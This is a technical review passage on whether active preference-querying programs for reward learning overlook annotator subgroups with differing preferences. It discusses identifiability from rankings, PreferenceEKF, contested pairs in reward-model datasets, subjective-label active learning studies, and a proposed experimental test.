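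The proof of the second theorem shows how to construct two different populations whose rankings have the same frequencies. Suppose users rank three shelves, and nobody cares about the difference between the middle and bottom ones. In one population, 70% of users put the top shelf first 40% of the time, and 30% put it first 80% of the time. In the other, 20% put it first 20% of the time, and 80% put it first 60% of the time. Both populations put the top shelf first in 52% of rankings and second in 29%, and the frequencies of all six orders match, but only the second population includes a group that dislikes the top shelf. Three-item rankings can therefore show that users are not all indifferent without showing what the groups want.

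Zhao and colleagues point to a published analysis that divided Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. With five candidates, rankings can fail to identify a unique set of groups once there are three or more, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

The formula gives a sufficient but not necessary condition. Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of four items always identify two groups, although the formula gives only one for K = 4. The formula also gives one for K = 2, but pairs can sometimes reveal two groups. This is impossible if there are only two items in total. With many items, it depends on the groups, as the shelf and speed questions showed.

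Myers and colleagues extend the guarantee to programs that choose K items at a time from a larger pool. Two different mixtures must have different parameters on some set of K items, and by the original theorem they predict different rankings for that set. The guarantee assumes unlimited rankings, so we can conclude little from it about a program that has collected 15.

The five-group simulation used rankings of six items, for which the formula covers only two groups, but the program still learned. The exceptions in the last column of the table don't settle that case either, since they concern mixtures over six items in total, while the simulation drew its sets of six from a much larger pool. Each group also had only three weights, which had to account for the rankings of many overlapping sets.

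### What each format asks of annotators

The next table compares the formats for the three-shelf population, whose groups gain or lose 2.2 per shelf. It gives the average evidence against indifference from each annotator and the number of annotators typically needed to reach odds of 20 to 1. All figures are calculated from the choice model.

| Question | Choices each | Clips watched each | Evidence each | Annotators | Clips watched in total |
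|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle or bottom shelf, once | 1 | 2 | 0 | No number suffices | – |
| Middle or bottom shelf, twice | 2 | 4 | 0.32 bits | 14 | 56 |
| Top or bottom shelf, twice | 2 | 4 | 0.84 bits | 6 | 24 |
| Favourite of three shelves | 1 | 3 | 0.22 bits | 20 | 60 |
| Ranking of three shelves | 2 | 3 | 0.67 bits | 7 | 21 |

The first row covers the common practice of collecting repeated labels from different people, which measures the split precisely but cannot explain it. The ranking needs the fewest clips, although asking twice about the two extreme shelves comes close. Which shelves the program compares matters more here than whether it uses rankings or linked pairs.

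Longer rankings quickly become laborious. Sorting six clips can take up to ten pairwise comparisons, and sorting eight can take up to 16. Rankings also have a version of the memory problem, because indifferent people who list the shelves from top to bottom or bottom to top, just to have some order, would look like two opposed groups.

The formats also differ in what the developer has to store. A ranking or a three-way choice needs no record of who gave it. Two linked answers need only a random code that lasts for one session, which the developer can delete after counting how many people repeated their answer. Asking again after several days requires a way to reach the same person, such as an account.

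The more answers are linked to one user, the more they reveal about the user's subgroup. In the shelf example, a user who chooses the middle shelf twice has a 99% probability of belonging to the first group. This inference is harmless when it concerns where to put bananas, but Xu and colleagues used the same kind of inference in a survey experiment to predict people's views on contested questions, including religion and politics.

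Saravanan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which most answers stay unlinked and only a small calibration set contains repeat answers from the same annotator. An active querying program could reserve these repeats for pairs that remain evenly split after a few dozen answers. It would need a separate rule to do this, because a single-reward model assigns the same expected information gain to a repeat as to an answer from a new annotator.

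## What happens with human annotators

Most experiments on active querying simulate annotators who share one reward function, so they cannot show whether a program fails to detect subgroups with different preferences. Zhou and Biyik also tested their method, PreferenceEKF, on answers from a crowd. PreferenceEKF selects questions by information gain under a single neural reward, so it is a good method to check for this problem.

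### A Gaussian belief over a neural reward

The networks in their main experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units and therefore more than 4,000 weights. A Gaussian belief over all of them would need at least 16 million variances and covariances. PreferenceEKF instead keeps a Gaussian over a list z of only 200 numbers and calculates the weights θ from it:

θ = Az + θ*

The matrix A holds the main directions in which the weights moved during a warm-up of 420 gradient descent steps on eight labelled comparisons. θ* holds the weights at the end of the warm-up.

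After each answer, the program updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track hidden quantities, such as a robot's position, from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate. It then shifts the mean in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual answers, and narrows the Gaussian. To choose the next question, the program draws 100 reward functions from the belief and estimates each question's information gain from the answers they predict.

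The filter assumes a noise variance of 0.07 for every answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry variance is p(1 − p). The precision that an answer adds is therefore proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so the split in the answers no longer cancels out of the expected gain. After the same number of answers, and ignoring the small drift that the method allows, an evenly contested pair would have only about 36% of the expected gain of a pair on which 90% agree. PreferenceEKF should therefore stop asking about contested pairs sooner than agreed ones.

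Zhou and Biyik ran their main tests on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. In each task, the program selected 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A simulated annotator answered according to the task's true reward, but got about 5% to 15% of questions wrong. Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty, scoring each by the average log probability it gave to test answers over the whole run.

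| Method | Active minus random selection | p-value | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over the active version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | Below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | Below 0.001 | 0.01 (not significant) |

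PreferenceEKF was also fast, taking 12 minutes for an active run, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling, the only method that predicted about as well. But PreferenceEKF's advantage came mostly from how it represents and updates the reward posterior, since it did almost as well with random questions.

### The crowd-label test

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with human ones from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform with large crowdsourced feedback datasets. None of the five methods predicted the human answers well, and no active version beat its random counterpart.

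They suggest that the crowd's preferences were multimodal and that their methods could not capture this. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they did not test it. All five methods fit a single reward, and the paper doesn't report results by annotator or fit a mixture model to the same answers. They propose particle filters for future work. Particle filters can represent a belief with several peaks, but they too would need a choice model with several reward functions.

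Careless answers could produce the same result. When answers to a pair split evenly, the best predictor that doesn't know who is answering gets an average log probability of −0.69, whether the annotators disagree or guess. The annotators may also have judged the movements by qualities missing from the network's inputs. Even with simulated answers, active selection didn't significantly help PreferenceEKF or dropout, so only three of the five methods could have lost an advantage with human annotators.

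The test was probably also too short to show a program abandoning contested questions. With only 60 answers to estimate 200 parameters, the program could become certain enough about only a few features to stop asking about them. Zhou and Biyik could test the simplest alternative explanation, random error, by simulating one annotator who makes enough random errors to be as hard to predict as the crowd. If active selection lost its advantage with that annotator too, subgroups would not be needed to explain the crowd result.

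### Contested pairs can look settled

The two-shelf calculations assumed that a contested pair has a fitted reward difference near zero. *Diverging Preferences* tested how reward models score such pairs, using the individual judgements behind two chatbot datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five.

Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those with only ties and slight preferences. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, which makes these contested questions in the sense used so far.

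The researchers also examined samples of the disagreements by hand and found that many had several causes. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or an unclear request, but a model that treated all of it as taste would also preserve some mistakes.

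They then trained reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested whether these could identify the contested pairs. The signal was a small reward difference for a single-reward model and mainly a wide spread for a distributional model. The table shows how often a contested pair gave a stronger signal than a pair on which annotators agreed, so 50% is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
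|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every answer | 44% | 49% |
| Mean and variance, trained as in distributional preference learning | 55% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, also trained on ties and strength of preference | 62% | 58% |
| Predicted distribution of 1-to-5 ratings | – | 65% |

In these datasets, the single-reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Majority voting cannot fully explain this, because training on every answer did not help. A likely reason is that each pair has only a few answers, so the network relies on features such as length that recur across thousands of pairs. If most annotators like detailed responses, the network will favour the longer response even when a pair's four annotators were split.

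This changes the prediction for active querying but doesn't remove the problem. A program may skip a contested question because the preferred option seems clear, much as with the 60 to 40 split over the shelves. Rules that select near-ties, such as maximum entropy sampling, would not reliably find such questions either.

The spread of a distributional model is a better signal, but a weak one. Suppose a program asked follow-up questions about the 10% of MultiPref pairs where the better mean-and-variance model gave the strongest signal. If the signals for contested and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 20% of the selected pairs would be strongly contested, compared with 11% of all pairs.

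Using a language model as the annotator hides the disagreement. The judge tested in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

### Active learning on subjective labels

More evidence about human disagreement comes from classification studies, in which a model learns which category people assign to a text or an image. These studies use real annotators and some of the same selection rules, but they do not involve reward learning. Each label describes one item instead of comparing a pair, and an emotion classifier can have 28 possible answers instead of two.

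In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) compared three rules on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. Their program started with a frozen language model and sampled many versions of its final layer to represent uncertainty. It selected 500 comments in each of 20 rounds. The table shows the final accuracy against the majority label in each of three runs.

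| Selection rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |

Information gain failed badly, probably for reasons other than annotator disagreement. Inoshita and Ueno attribute the failure to the program choosing too many comments from rare emotions and ignoring overlap among the 500 comments in a batch. Rare emotions have no close counterpart in pairwise preferences, where a developer can shuffle the two options so that each answer is equally common. But a preference program could also select hundreds of nearly identical questions, which the D-optimal designs described earlier guard against.

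They also found that the second term of information gain, the average entropy given the parameters, tended to be higher for emotions on which annotators disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data, with a wide margin of error because there were only about two dozen emotions. Since information gain subtracts this term, it partly discounts human disagreement in real data too.

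Comparing several models does not reliably reveal disagreement either. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on one label per image. All eight gave the same answer on 50.4% of images of animals and vehicles, and 33.5% of images of facial expressions, where the human labels were not unanimous. These percentages exaggerate the problem because a single dissenting label counts as disagreement. Fifty-one people labelled each animal or vehicle image, so random errors at a rate of 1% would produce at least one dissenting label on 40% of those images. A more informative measure is the rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement, which was only 0.24 to 0.55 across both datasets. Comparing the models improved it only modestly.

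Researchers can also choose deliberately how to treat disagreement. In *ActiveLab*, Goh and Mueller (2023) assume that each item has one correct label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. Their program estimates a consensus label for each item and requests another label where the consensus seems least reliable. A disputed item therefore gets priority at first, but the program assigns less value to another label once many people have disagreed about the item. It also gives more weight to annotators who agree with others. According to the paper, ActiveLab trained more accurate classifiers on images and tables with far fewer labels than many popular methods.

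ActiveLab's weighting would disadvantage a minority if the disagreement were real. Suppose the shelf users, split 60 to 40, answer a long list of questions, a quarter of them about the shelves. On the rest, everyone favors the same option, and each person chooses it 90% of the time. If each option is the consensus answer equally often, ActiveLab's formula would give members of the larger group a weight of 0.51 and members of the smaller group 0.45. Each member of the smaller group would count for about 12% less, even though everyone answers equally consistently.

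### Recording and choosing the annotator

Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, give every annotator a separate output layer, or head, on a shared language model. The model can then estimate its uncertainty about one annotator's label, or how much the heads disagree. They tested it on two hate-speech datasets. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, all labelled by the same six people. The other has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 people.

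With random selection, the model with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best active method with a single head, and its uncertainty matched human disagreement much more closely. Because the two methods used different models, this result shows the value of recording who answered, but not of selecting better questions.

Wang and Plank also compared five selection rules, all with separate heads. A rule based on the combined uncertainty of all the heads generally did well, but the differences were small. On the Gab posts, the five rules gave about equally good predictions of the majority label. On the tweets, random selection was slightly better than the combined rule for estimating disagreement. With about 30% of the labels, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on all of them. In one example, it scored 52.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure, compared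 with 55.8 after training on every label.

In preliminary tests, collecting every available opinion on fewer items generally worked better than collecting one opinion on more items. Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé also treat disagreement as legitimate when selecting items, but their model has a single output head. According to Wang and Plank, their method outperformed learning without active selection.

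Of these studies, *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether selection loses subgroups. The researchers trained the same small language model under every selection rule and measured its performance for the worst-off annotators, the 10% whose labels it predicted least well. In the comparison below, the program selected items either at random or by the entropy of the model's prediction, then collected all available labels for each item.

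| Task | Selection | Share of all labels used | Score for the worst-off (higher is better) | Distance from their labels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot replies | Random | 99.9% | 13.3 | 0.425 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | Entropy | 99.9% | 11.7 | 0.427 |
| Care as a moral value in tweets | Random | 99.8% | 39.2 | 0.255 |
| Care as a moral value in tweets | Entropy | 87.3% | 35.7 | 0.253 |
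| Dehumanising comments | Random | 39.9% | 0 | 0.496 |
| Dehumanising comments | Entropy | 75.3% | 0 | 0.497 |

There is no clear sign that entropy selection harmed the worst-off. It had the lower score on two tasks, but the distances barely changed. On the safety task, both rules used nearly every label, so the gap there is probably due to chance variation between training runs. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the two rules used different amounts of data on the other two tasks.

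The study also selected items by entropy rather than information gain, and the two should fail in different ways. Maximum entropy sampling should keep returning to disputed items, and van der Meer and colleagues saw evidence of this. When the program collected one label at a time on the moral-values task, entropy selection at first made predictions for individual annotators worse. They explain that it kept requesting labels for tweets it already had, even though the disagreement about them could not be resolved.

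Choosing the annotator had a larger effect. On the safety task, where each conversation had about 73 labels, one rule picked the available annotator whose past labelling was least like everyone else's. The distance to the worst-off annotators' labels was 0.370 under this rule, compared with 0.453 when annotators were picked at random. But the distance to the whole population's labels rose from 0.100 to 0.142, because the program oversampled unusual opinions. The other datasets had only three or four labels per item, so there were few annotators to choose from and little benefit.

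### A decisive test

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single-reward program's questions. Myers and colleagues came close with their M = 1 comparison, but they changed both the questions and the model fitted to the answers. A clean test would keep the final model the same:

1. Recruit annotators with known differences, established from a separate set of questions that neither program can see.
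2. Let a single-reward program and a mixture program each choose questions by information gain. Give them the same pool, the same budget and the same sequence of annotators. A third program should ask at random.
3. Fit the same mixture model to each of the three sets of answers.
4. Compare how well the three fits predict the smaller group's answers to contested questions, which the experimenter has drawn at random and set aside beforehand.

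All three programs should collect rankings, or several linked answers from each person, so that the mixture can separate the groups. The run must also be long enough for the single-reward program's questions to shift away from a contested feature, which took a few dozen answers in the shelf calculation. The experimenter should record how many of each program's questions concern contested features, since a drop in accuracy without a drop in those questions would need another explanation. A population with one shared reward function would serve as a control.

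Existing preference datasets are poorly suited to this test. With four annotators per pair, a program would often select an annotator who never judged the pair it had chosen. The test also needs many answers from the smaller group. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 70% to 75%, each program needs about 1,250 test answers from that group, if the programs don't share answers. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, a random sample would need about 12,500 answers to include that many from it. Testing all the fits on the same answers would reduce the number, but the experimenter would still have to repeat the procedure several times to distinguish the effect from chance.

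If the mixture worked equally well for the smaller group whichever program chose the questions, developers could collect answers with a simple single-reward program and look for groups afterwards. If it worked less well with the single-reward program's answers, changing the model later would not be enough, and developers would have to ask the annotators the questions that program had skipped.
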